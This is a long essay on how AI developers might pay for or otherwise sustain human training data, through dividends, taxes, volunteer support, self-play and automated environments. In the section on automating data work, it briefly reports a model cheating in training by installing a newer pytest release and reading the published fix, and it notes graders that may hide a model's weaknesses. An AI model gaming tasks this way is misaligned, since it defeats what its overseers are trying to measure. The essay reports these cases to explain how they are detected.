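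One reply is that the money gives people time to make things. A payment of $1,030 would replace about 40 hours' pay for someone earning $25 an hour, so a nurse could take a week off to write about a rare complication. But probably few recipients would use the money this way, and the fund would pay for everyone's week to get a small number of useful weeks. The California working group's plan to spend on shared resources seems better suited to the problem, because public spending on education covers some of the years it takes to become an expert, while hourly wages for training AI don't. The group also proposed tax credits for companies that put non-personal data into public trusts, which would widen access to existing data.

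A stronger reply is that a dividend doesn't depend on human data keeping its value. If models one day learn everything they need from their own output, developers will stop hiring experts and buying licences. A public fund with shares in the developers would keep paying, and might pay more, because developers would have lower costs. This is a good reason to want a dividend as a way of sharing the gains from AI, but it doesn't show that a dividend would keep people producing data. A government that adopted one could still need wages, licences or contributor equity to maintain the supply.

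Vincent's tax does connect the two. In the example above, a developer that accounts for half its data saves $500 million in tax, so it could spend up to that much on licences and documentation without being worse off. It would have a reason to pay even for material it could lawfully use for free. The tax also fixes a weakness in Weyl and Castro Fernandez's revenue-sharing method, which would let a developer cut its payments by using more model-generated text. Under Vincent's rules, synthetic data inherits the obligations of the models and data behind it.

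But the credit rewards accounting for data rather than creating it. A licence for an archive from 1995 could reduce the tax as much as a commission for new reporting if both helped the model equally. Publishers could also keep most of the money, as they apparently do with existing licences. Larger credits for recent work and for payments that reach individual creators would help with these problems but would complicate the rules. The experiments would also be expensive, and methods for tracing a model's abilities to its data are still unreliable. Vincent acknowledges that attribution will always be imperfect and suggests starting with broad tiers of evidence.

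The tax would also raise less money as companies accounted for more of their data, and a company that accounted for all of it would owe almost nothing. The tax is meant to pay the public and to push money towards data producers, but it can't fully do both. Vincent accepts this, since he would be content with either large public funds or a working market in which creators bargain collectively and receive fees and royalties.

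### Investment, capture and people abroad

The Sanders bill would cost investors half of their holdings in every large AI company. Economists often regard a one-time tax on existing wealth as less harmful than a yearly one, because nobody can undo an investment already made. But this tax would also apply to companies that grew later. If a startup worth $2 billion had AI sales of $199 million, selling slightly more would push it over the bill's threshold and cost its owners $1 billion, so they might limit its growth or split it up. The argument for a one-time tax also depends on investors believing that Congress would never repeat it.

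The Center Square reported warnings that the bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work offshore. To prevent this, the bill would continue to tax companies that move their headquarters but keep American management or mostly the same shareholders. That wouldn't stop investors from funding a new company in another country.

Korea's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% on the day Kim's post suggested a citizen dividend, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). It recovered some of the loss after he explained that he meant to fund the dividend from existing tax revenue. This suggests that investors fear a new charge on companies more than redistribution itself, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

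A fee on words affects customers more than investors. The National Taxpayers Union expects consumers to bear the cost of data dividends, and companies would probably pass on a fee that was hundreds of times their costs. Someone who generated 200,000 words a year would pay $200 in higher prices and get $200 back. The dividend would mainly move money from heavy users of AI to light ones. Vincent hopes to avoid harming investment by taxing only the rents that a company can't trace to fairly acquired data, but tax officials would have to be able to tell rents from ordinary profit.

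Public ownership also gives the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. DeHaven notes that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can sue them, and argues that it could not stay neutral as an owner. A safety rule that lowered AI share prices by 10% would cut the Sanders fund's yearly payout by $35 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. This could explain why OpenAI would give away shares voluntarily, though Altman may also believe in the idea. A related worry is that citizens with a stake might be less willing to object to harmful uses of AI.

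Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and no party could hold more than four seats. That limits one party's influence over the commission but not the industry's, because the commission's payouts would depend on AI companies' share prices. Norway's sovereign wealth fund avoids much of this conflict by investing its oil revenue in thousands of companies around the world. The OpenAI proposal is closer to that approach than the Sanders bill, because its fund would also hold assets outside AI. Diversifying would also protect households. If AI shares lost half their value, the Sanders payment would fall to about $515, even though the government had paid nothing for the shares.

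A government could avoid some of these problems by giving shares directly to citizens, but RadicalxChange advises against it. When Russia distributed shares in state companies in the 1990s, well-placed buyers quickly bought them cheaply, which led to an oligarchy. A collective fund that can't easily sell its stake prevents this, but it leaves more power with whoever runs the fund.

Every American proposal also leaves out most of the people whose work trained the models, and readers from several countries complained about this in the comments on Schneier's essay. Raghavan and Schneier respond that American data is the most valuable for models used in the United States, and that other countries can charge their own fees, as they do with sales taxes. A per-word fee can work in any country where people use AI, while a tax on shares works well only where the companies are. Kenya, for example,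 could charge for words generated in Nairobi but could not acquire half of OpenAI.

Sharing the money worldwide would make each payment small. The Sanders fund's $350 billion would give about $44 to each of 8 billion people. Vincent finds a single global fund morally attractive but expects national or regional funds to be more realistic, with treaties directing part of their income to international public goods. He would also tax revenue where companies earn it rather than only where they train their models, so that countries without AI developers could collect some of it.

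## Supporting people who contribute without pay

Wages, licences, revenue shares and dividends all pay people, but volunteers wrote much of the data that developers value most. According to *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026), the Stack Exchange network alone supplies about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a collection widely used for pretraining. Coding models also learned from open-source software, which programmers publish for anyone to use and change. Supporters of these projects want to protect people's original reasons for contributing, which they worry money could damage.

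### What volunteers get in return

People answer questions on Stack Overflow to practise their skills, impress employers, collect reputation points or help someone. Recognition strengthens these motives. In field experiments that Wachs and colleagues review, awards with no cash value made Wikipedia editors about 20% more likely to keep editing. Tokens of thanks from fellow editors raised productivity by 60%, and the effect lasted more than 90 days.

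In 2022, Wachs and colleagues ran an experiment on 22,856 Stack Overflow users, giving one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the people whose questions got extra upvotes had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of those whose questions got none. The difference remained after twelve weeks, and a second upvote had no further effect.

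The upvote worked partly because Stack Overflow shows upvoted questions to more people. More of those questions got an answer, and people who had received help seem to have become more willing to give it. This effect depends on having other people around to reply, which makes it harder to save a shrinking forum with badges and points. The experiment ended weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how much an upvote would achieve on a forum that AI had emptied. Recognition can also bring in the wrong material. Reddit users who received a Gold award from another user posted more, but they posted more of what had already won them praise, which is unlikely to be frontier data.

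### How payment can weaken motivation

Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* that developers rely too much on pay. They base this on crowding out, in which a reward weakens a person's own reasons for doing something.

The best-known experiment, by the psychologist Mark Lepper and colleagues in 1973, involved preschool children who already liked drawing. The researchers promised some children a reward for drawing, surprised others with the same reward afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. Later, when the children could choose an activity, those promised a reward spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who got nothing and 18% for those who got a surprise reward. The drawings made for a promised reward were also slightly worse.

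The amount of money matters too. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini asked students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were paid nothing per answer got about 28 right, those paid a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer got 23, and those paid a whole shekel got almost 35. This suggests that $85 an hour is unlikely to discourage an expert, but sending each Reddit user $1.20 a year might lead them to contribute less.

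Santy and colleagues use crowding out to explain why data collection goes wrong when companies design it for speed and scale. A company splits the work into tasks that take seconds, so that thousands of people can do them at once. The workers lose sight of what the work is for and do it only for the money. Quality falls, often unnoticed, because careful judgements are hard to tell from hurried ones. The company then raises pay and tightens control, which further weakens workers' own motivation to do the work well. Eventually workers let a chatbot do it, as Mercor's retail specialist did under time pressure.

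That example supports the argument about speed better than the argument about pay. Santy and colleagues say that freelance platforms, which offer larger jobs and higher pay, often get better work than platforms that pay pennies for each small task. The evidence is therefore stronger against rushed, fragmented, badly paid work than against payment in general. It also mostly concerns people who already enjoyed an activity, and few people write rubrics for enjoyment.

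### Collecting data without paying for each task

Santy and colleagues propose that developers stop controlling every task and instead create settings where people do something they want to do anyway. They value what they call naturalness, meaning that the data shows how people behave when nobody has asked them for it.

People also contribute data without pay when they use products that are useful to them. A robot vacuum cleaner records the layout of a home while it cleans, and Tesla's cars record how people drive. The owner gets a clean floor or a better car, and the company gets data without extra effort from the owner. But this requires expensive hardware and customers who trust the company, so it does not suit a developer that only wants data. Automation can also cut off the supply, since a car that drives itself no longer records how its owner would have driven.

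Games are another way to encourage people to contribute without pay. In the ESP Game, which launched in 2004, players worked together to label pictures and produced millions of labels that helped Google's image search. Researchers have since used Minecraft to record people talking as they work towards a goal, the kind of conversation that is usually private. Foldit, a game about folding proteins, and Zooniverse, where volunteers classify images of galaxies, have kept people interested for years. However, Santy and colleagues know of no game that has supplied machine learning data for long. Games are also hard to design well, and they suit everyday reasoning and conversation better than professional expertise. For example, it is hard to imagine a game that tax lawyers would play for fun while showing how they handle the sale of a family business.

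Santy and colleagues also suggest rewarding contributors afterwards without promising anything in advance, as with the children who got a surprise reward. This could work once, but people would then expect another reward, and it would become an ordinary payment.

### Gans's model of volunteers and AI

The economist Gans (2024) argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* that AI will push volunteers towards harder and more useful contributions.

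Suppose someone posts a question on a forum, and contributors see it one at a time, in random order. Once anyone answers, every contributor gains *αV*, the value they place on the community having the answer. The person who writes it also gains *u*, from satisfaction or reputation, and pays a cost. Part of the cost, *C*, is the same for everyone, and part depends on the person. A contributor who does nothing can still enjoy *αV* if somebody else answers later, so contributors free-ride on each other. Each answers only if their personal cost is below a limit *ĉ*, at which answering and waiting are equally good:

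*αV* + *u* − *C* − *ĉ* = *δF* / (1 − *δ*(1 − *F*)) × *αV*.

Here *F* is the probability that the next contributor will answer, and *δ* is a number below 1 that is higher when people mind waiting less. The right-hand side is the value of leaving the question to others.

Now suppose that an AI system instantly answers every question with a personal cost below some level, and people post only the questions it can't answer. The next contributor is then less likely to be able to answer a question that reaches the forum, so *F* falls, and so does the value of waiting. Contributors can no longer count on someone else to answer, so they take on harder questions than before.

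For illustration, suppose *αV* is 8, *δ* is 0.9, *u* and *C* cancel out, and personal costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The AI system answers everything that costs less than 2.

| | Chance that the next contributor answers | Highest cost people accept | Highest cost if the reward rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 25% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| With AI | 15% | 3.5 | 3.9 |

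People answer less often with AI, but they give about three times as many answers that the AI system can't produce itself. The answers useful for training it are now those that take between 2 and 3.5 units of effort, compared with 2 to 2.5 without AI.

The last column shows why Gans thinks explicit rewards are less effective than before. Raising the reward by 1 raises the highest cost people will accept by 0.6 without AI but only 0.5 with it. A reward makes each contributor more willing to answer but also more confident that someone else will. When few people are willing to answer, each additional willing person makes waiting noticeably more attractive. Gans finds that a developer would therefore decline to pay for some answers that are worth more than they cost.

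### What the hopeful result depends on

In Gans's model, contributors care whether the community gets an answer. If they cared only about their own reward, there would be no free-riding for AI to reduce, and they would have no new reason to take on harder questions. The result also depends on people noticing when an AI answer is wrong and then going to the forum. If they believe the wrong answer, or keep rewording the question for the chatbot, the hard question never reaches a person who could answer it.

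The forum also has to stay open and keep attracting contributors. Gans points out that a site funded by advertising might lose too much income to cover its fixed costs, in which case AI developers might need to support it. He doesn't model how people become contributors. In Wachs and colleagues' experiment, the contributors had come with a question and stayed to answer other people's. If beginners take their questions to a chatbot instead, the forum could have plenty of hard questions but, a few years later, too few people who can answer them.

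The most doubtful assumption is that the personal reward *u* stays the same. Gans accepts that it could fall if fewer people are there to give credit, or if volunteers dislike giving their work to commercial AI developers. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models open-source software in which AI does reduce the reward, and reaches the opposite conclusion. Maintainers, who look after a program and fix its faults, often earn a living from the attention of its users, who may hire them, buy a paid version or spread their reputation. When a coding agent chooses and installs the program, its user may not know the program's name.

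Koren and colleagues cite Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages. Its creator said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, although more people used Tailwind than ever. In their model, maintainers lose more from this drop in attention than they gain from the time AI saves them, so people publish fewer programs and the average quality falls. The result reverses if only professional developers use AI to build software and everyone else still uses programs directly. Maintainers then save time without losing their audience, and they publish more.

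The two models differ mainly on whether AI cuts volunteers off from the people they help. Gans's model probably fits contributors who just want a problem solved, and Koren and colleagues' model fits those who need an audience. Many open-source contributors need an audience, so the loss of attention looks like the more serious risk for open source.

### Funding the project instead of the people

A funder can support a volunteer project without paying for each article or answer, for example by covering its server, software and legal costs. This avoids most of the crowding-out problem.

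The clearest example is Wikimedia Enterprise, a service of the Wikimedia Foundation. Wikipedia's text is free, but Enterprise sells fast, reliable access to companies that need huge amounts of it. For the year to June 2025, Enterprise reported 13 paying customers, revenue of $8.3 million, up 148% from the previous year, and expenses of $4.4 million. The surplus covered the losses of its first three years, leaving a total profit of $646,000 since 2022. *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* (Wright, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the Foundation announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity as partners.

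Those are large customers, but $8.3 million was only 4% of the Foundation's revenue. Google alone pays Reddit about seven times as much each year. The Foundation also caps Enterprise at 30% of its revenue, or roughly $60 million at the current total, so that it stays dependent on small donors rather than on a few companies. Enterprise can't charge for the articles themselves, so its price reflects what developers save by not collecting and cleaning the text, which may be far less than the articles are worth to them.

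Donations remain the main source of money, and AI could make them harder to raise. The Foundation says automated traffic adds to its costs, so donors partly pay for the programs that copy its pages. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia's UK Donation Plea Sparks Viral Backlash Over Its $328M Reserves* (2026) reports that a British appeal for donations in December 2026 drew complaints from people who pointed to the Foundation's assets. Readers who hear that Amazon and Microsoft are paying might give less, in which case some of Enterprise's income would only replace lost donations.

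The Foundation spends some of its money on grants. Wikimedia Australia, a volunteer association, received A$1.34 million in the year to June 2026, according to its *Treasurer's Report* (2026). About 95% came from two annual grants of roughly A$635,000 each from the Wikimedia Community Fund. Such grants can support volunteers without paying them for their edits, but this association would struggle if the Foundation's income fell.

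Developers can also give back in kind instead of in cash, as they do under some of Enterprise's contracts, though its accounts don't value this support separately. *From Competition to Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on AI systems and forums, argues for treating the two as partners that exchange information without money. For example, a developer could send a forum the questions its model fails to answer. That would cost little, and it would fix one weakness in Gans's argument, because hard questions would reach people even when users didn't post them. It would also give contributors an audience, although they might feel they were working for the developer for free.

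### Volunteers who resent the companies

Many volunteers meant their work as a gift, and may object when companies profit from it. Santy and colleagues argue that people keep contributing as long as the exchange seems fair, and that trust breaks down when a third party starts to benefit. Some Stack Overflow users altered or deleted their posts to stop companies from training on them. The site banned some of them, and other users boycotted the site. Photographers on the image site Unsplash uploaded less, and more of them left, after their pictures went into an AI training dataset.

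The Unsplash case is stronger evidence because it concerns what contributors did after a particular dataset came out. The Stack Overflow protests show that some people were angry enough to destroy their own work, but not how many stopped contributing out of anger rather than because users had started asking chatbots the easy questions.

Volunteers can become more resentful when a platform keeps the money their work brings in. Reddit's "other revenue", which includes its data licences, reached $35 million in one quarter of 2025, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Some volunteers would accept a share. In interviews for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), a Reddit moderator joked that nobody would turn down more moderating for "a little cut". Payment may therefore crowd out volunteers' own motivation less for tedious upkeep than for writing answers, which they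 are more likely to enjoy.

Other volunteers may want credit more than cash. In its brief in the New York Times case, the Wikimedia Foundation argues that chatbots which fetch and reproduce pages should follow those pages' licences. For Wikipedia, that means naming the source and keeping the material under the same open licence, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*. Credit would protect part of the reward *u* at almost no cost to developers. But a name under a chatbot's answer brings an editor little recognition if nobody clicks on it, and the brief gives the Foundation's view, which its editors don't always share.

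In mid-2026 more than 1,000 of Wikipedia's volunteer editors signed a pledge of solidarity with Wikimedia Foundation staff who were trying to form a union, after the Foundation dissolved a team that worked on volunteers' requests. Some proposed to stop all editing except the removal of serious vandalism, according to Beutler Ink's *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*. Although the dispute had nothing to do with AI companies, it suggests that unpaid contributors will organise when they think an institution has treated people unfairly. A developer that relies on Wikipedia has no contract obliging its editors to keep writing.

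## The view that models will make their own data

Wages, licences and grants to volunteers are worth paying only while models need new material from people, and some AI researchers expect that need to shrink each year. Models already write much of their own practice material. Where a verifier can check the results, models can keep improving without more human text to imitate.

### Learning from experience

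The best-known defence of this view is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Sutton developed several basic methods of reinforcement learning, and Silver was a key developer of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 (TechRepublic, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Imitation is also limited, because human data doesn't include theorems or medicines that nobody has discovered.

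Proponents of this view want models to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that a model produces by acting and seeing what happens. This data gets harder as the model improves. A program that plays chess against itself, for example, always faces an opponent as good as it is, whereas a fixed set of exercises soon becomes too easy.

The idea comes from games. AlphaGo combined human play with games against itself, while AlphaZero became superhuman without any human examples, as *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Given only the rules, AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. AlphaProof, a later theorem-proving program, began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. People therefore supplied about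 one proof in a thousand.

Silver and Sutton also respond to the worry about by-product data. A system that learned from experience would track a patient's rash itself instead of relying on a doctor's notes, and its reward would depend on whether the patient recovered. They call this a grounded reward. An expert who marks treatment plans in advance can't reward a better idea that they fail to recognise. If such systems work, their own records will replace the doctor's notes and could be more complete.

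### Rewriting existing text

Rewriting is a much less ambitious method, and developers already use it on a huge scale. A developer has a small model turn a web page into something like a tutorial, then adds the result to the pretraining data. A page about ferry fares could become a table with a question about it, or an arithmetic problem with a worked solution.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested which instructions for rewriting web pages work best. For each instruction, they trained a small model from scratch on half rewritten and half original text, then averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. The best collection of ordinary web text gave a score of 13.8 out of 100, compared with 15.3 for pages rewritten as mathematics problems and 14.8 for pages rewritten as tables. Simple paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia did worse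 than ordinary text.

A rewriting model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced slightly better training text than one with 27 billion. Niklaus and colleagues used what they had learned to produce 486 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), or about 365 billion words, for as little as a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods. At the very low wage in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate, paying people to type that many words would cost about $780 million.

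People still supplied all the source pages and half the training mixture. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that mixing rewritten and natural text works better than using either alone. Rewriting can add worked steps that help a model learn to calculate, but it can't add facts, so rewriting last year's page on ferry fares won't give this year's fares. The method therefore reduces developers' need for more ordinary text but does little to replace reports of recent events.

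### Many attempts and one verifier

Reinforcement learning with a verifier produces new answers instead of new versions of old text. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training in which the model receives 1,568 tasks at each step and makes 16 attempts at each task, or about 25,000 attempts per step. Software tests or an AI grader then score the attempts.

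In the simplest version, each attempt is weighted by how far its score is above or below the average for its task. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above it and a failing one is 0.25 below. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the scores are all the same, and Xiaomi's system drops the task from that step. Xiaomi also uses a model to compare attempts, so that a clean, short solution scores higher than a clumsy one that passes the same tests.

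Each step produces about 3 billion tokens of training text, nearly all of it from the model and its tools. Over the whole process, the larger of Xiaomi's two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, using $2.6 million of computing. By comparison, a large order of expert rubrics can cost $85 million in pay alone, though Xiaomi's figure excludes the cost of preparing the tasks.

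Many of those tasks still came from people. Xiaomi collected bug reports and code changes from GitHub, requests from its own employees, and data from licensed vendors. For security training it used OSS-Fuzz, a collection of tens of thousands of software flaws that people had confirmed by hand. AI developers could therefore still need programmers to supply problems even if they no longer need their solutions. That need may also shrink, because Xiaomi has agents that read existing code, pick out something it does and turn it into a new task without needing a bug report.

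### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, the model invents the problems too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did this with small programming puzzles. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then sees part of this set and has to work out the rest. For example, given the program and the output, it might have to find an input that fits. Nobody has to write an answer key, because running the code shows whether the answer is right.

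The model also earns a reward for inventing good puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a share *s* of its attempts, the reward for setting that puzzle is 1 − *s*, except that a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. With eight attempts, a puzzle solved once earns 0.875 and one solved seven times earns 0.125. The reward is therefore highest for puzzles the model can barely solve, whereas paid experts look for "stumpers".

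A model with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 points in mathematics from this training, although it had practised only on code. Across coding and mathematics, the method scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Larger models gained more. But the models had already learned language and programming from human text in pretraining, so "zero data" describes only the training that came afterwards.

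Systems in other areas apply the same idea and rely on people to different degrees. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) surveys several of them, including Agent0 and SPICE. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes Self-Play SWE-RL, in which one model plants bugs in software and then repairs them. *SCOPE* (2026) extends self-play to creative writing and research reports.

| System | What the model makes | What checks it | What people supplied |
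|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | The rules | The rules |
| AlphaProof | Formal proofs | A proof checker | About 100,000 proofs |
| Absolute Zero | Programming puzzles | Running the code | Pretraining text |
| Agent0 | Tasks that need tools | A majority vote of its own answers | Pretraining text |
| SPICE | Questions about documents | Reference answers it draws from them | Pretraining text and documents |
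| SCOPE | Open-ended tasks | Its own rubrics | Pretraining text |

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the pretraining text as well. They started with two untrained models. The first writes tiny programs, a computer runs them, and the second learns to predict the output one character at a time. The first model earns a reward when the output pushes the second further in the direction in which the second has been improving. Rewarding difficulty alone would fail, because random noise is very hard to predict but contains nothing to learn.

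As training continued, the learner became steadily better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, though it had never trained on any of them. Cowsik and colleagues used real data only to choose settings such as the learning rate. They call the work a proof of concept, and their models are far from useful chatbots. They expect such training to teach general patterns, such as repetition and nesting, but not what they call contingent information, the particular facts of our world. A model could learn from its own programs how a list works, but it could not learn who was on the *Titanic* without a record made by a person or an instrument.

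### A proof nobody had written

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that models can go beyond the human record. In November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof came as a four-page note and 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no paper.

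新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes four checks that the Lean community carried out within about a day. First, the community confirmed that the statement was right, since Lean would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. Alpöge had used the version in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where number theorists had already reviewed it. Dozens of people then compiled the code and got identical results. Two separate tools confirmed that the proof used no altered definitions or extra assumptions. Finally, several independently written checkers went through the whole proof, one of them in under four minutes, in case Lean itself had a fault. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community declared "full confidence" in the result.

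No earlier proof existed for the model to copy. Later models can also learn from this one, so a model has produced frontier data in the most demanding sense. A checker established the proof's quality without anyone reading its 17 million lines. This answers the objection that a model trained on human work can only recombine it, at least in fields with a checker.

People still supplied the problem, the library of definitions and the checker. Their contribution was small compared with the output, but the proof would have meant little without it. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) adds that the proof still lacks a complete human explanation. Lean can certify that a theorem is true even if nobody understands why, so mathematicians may have to work out much of the explanation themselves if they want to build on the proof.

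### Automating the data work

Outside mathematics, somebody has to write the tests, rubrics and practice environments, and AI is taking over much of this work too. One reason is that models outgrow tasks that people write by hand. *AutoGym* (2026) points out that hand-built environments are expensive to extend and stop being useful as models improve. In an example from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

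Xiaomi has described how it creates imaginary workplaces automatically. A planning agent decides which files and software each one should contain, guided by web searches and real documents. Other agents write the files and fill the databases, and a reviewer checks that names, dates and figures agree. Another agent explores the result and sets tasks with yes-or-no criteria for success. Xiaomi has produced thousands of environments this way. Human teams do much the same work in Mercor's world-building projects.

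Some environments supply the answers too. In *EnvLunch* (2026), a model learns data analysis from a database. Any valid sequence of queries is a possible task, and running it gives the correct answer, so nobody has to write tasks or label answers.

Automatic tests can be wrong, and training magnifies their errors because it rewards whatever passes. *UI-Mate* (2026), on training models to operate computers, requires every test to score 0 before the task starts and 1 when a reference solution is complete. This catches broken tests, but a test can meet both conditions and still misjudge other attempts. To catch such errors, Xiaomi has an agent attempt each coding task four times. An auditing agent then reads the attempts, independently judges which are correct, and flags any disagreement with the tests.

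Models also cheat, as when Xiaomi's model was asked to repair an old bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and installed a newer release and read the published fix. Xiaomi then had another agent look for such shortcuts, and it found many that nobody had noticed. The company cleaned up the environments and repeated the search until the agent found no more. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists other faults in generated environments, including impossible situations and contradictory rules.

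Rubrics are harder to automate because they describe what an expert would value. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, built a system for writing them at the data vendor Handshake. A model drafts five rubrics for a task. The system then compares how often answers from a strong model and a weak model meet each criterion:

edge = pass rate of strong answers − pass rate of weak answers.

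If four of five strong answers give the right filing deadline and only one of three weak answers does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, and the criterion is useful. If weak answers pass clearly more often than strong ones, the system deletes the criterion. The system keeps the draft rubric with the highest average edge, then writes deliberately bad answers to find out what the rubric misses.

Across five benchmarks, these rubrics agreed with human judgements 9% more closely than those of the best rival method. On four of the five, the standard of comparison was human-written rubrics, which Tkachenko and colleagues call the gold standard. They also suggest that experts could edit the generated drafts. Editing might make a ten-hour job at Mercor much shorter, so even a modest tool could cut demand for paid hours long before it replaces experts.

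Simpler methods do worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) found that rubrics a model writes directly can omit essential criteria. One checked only whether an answer named the right capital city, so an answer with another factual error could still get full marks. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generated rubrics focus on clarity and relevance and leave out specialist knowledge, which is what buyers pay experts for.

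AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next. Anthropic measured how often Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. The figure rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing which data to order next is a similar decision.

### Where nobody has a checker

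Supporters of this view accept that most human work has no automatic checker like Lean. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training* notes that tasks in ordinary language often lack a reliable automatic check, and that fully self-driven improvement remains an open problem. *SCOPE* is the most direct attempt to address the lack of checks. Its models write their own rubrics, and in creative writing they scored up to 7.4 points higher than models trained on human-curated data.

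Self-grading has a limit, though. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that a model's judgement of open-ended work can be no better than its own competence. The survey also cites a study which found that self-play collapses by default if either the data filtering or the link between reward and reality fails. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* warns that a grader learning alongside the model it grades may become more lenient and so hide the model's weaknesses.

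Feedback from the real world is also slow. AlphaProof could make 100 million proofs because each one was quick to check. A medical system can't try 100 million treatments on patients, and some results take years to appear. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-play programs never moved beyond closed games with exact rewards to open-ended problems. They expect agents that can act in the real world to close this gap.

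They also leave people in charge of the goals. A user might ask to get fitter, and the system would work out a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust it if the user was dissatisfied. They think a small amount of human data could guide a great deal of independent learning. But many of their grounded rewards also come from people, such as exam results, reports of pain or whether someone liked a cake. The incentive problem would remain, because developers would need fewer people to write for them but more people willing to be measured, and patients who distrust a company have good reason to refuse.

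Holders of this view disagree about which kind of self-made data matters. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that in 2026 Sutton and a colleague called synthetic data "a big mistake" because they want agents to learn from their own experience of the world. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton accepts that most current algorithms can't yet keep learning this way, and he expects superintelligent agents to take several decades. That forecast may be too slow after the Riemann proof. If it is right, a student who trains as a doctor or engineer today could spend most of a career working while models still need to learn from people.

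## Whether people have produced less since generative AI

Models will probably need some human data for years, so it matters whether people have already begun to produce less of it. They could do so for three reasons. Programmers may ask a chatbot instead of a forum, photographers may stop sharing pictures because they object to AI companies using them, and websites may lose so many visitors that they can no longer pay writers. Each reason may need a different remedy, since paying publishers, for example, won't bring back programmers who prefer the chatbot.

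### Questions on Stack Overflow

PPC Land (2026) used Stack Overflow's public database to count the new questions on the site each year.

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that people posted 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 207,169 in the peak month of March 2014. These counts leave out deleted questions, so they change with the date of the query. The total for July 2026 was 1,442 when queried in August but 1,175 when queried in late October. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the real fall is probably steeper.

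AI can't explain the whole decline, which began years before ChatGPT. Many users blamed moderators who closed questions quickly and treated beginners harshly. According to Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask*, a moderators' strike in 2023 and new rules on AI content also disrupted the site. But the number of questions fell much more slowly before ChatGPT, by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. At that pace, people would have asked about 817,000 questions in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. The strike ended in August 2023, so it can't explain why the fall got steeper in 2025.

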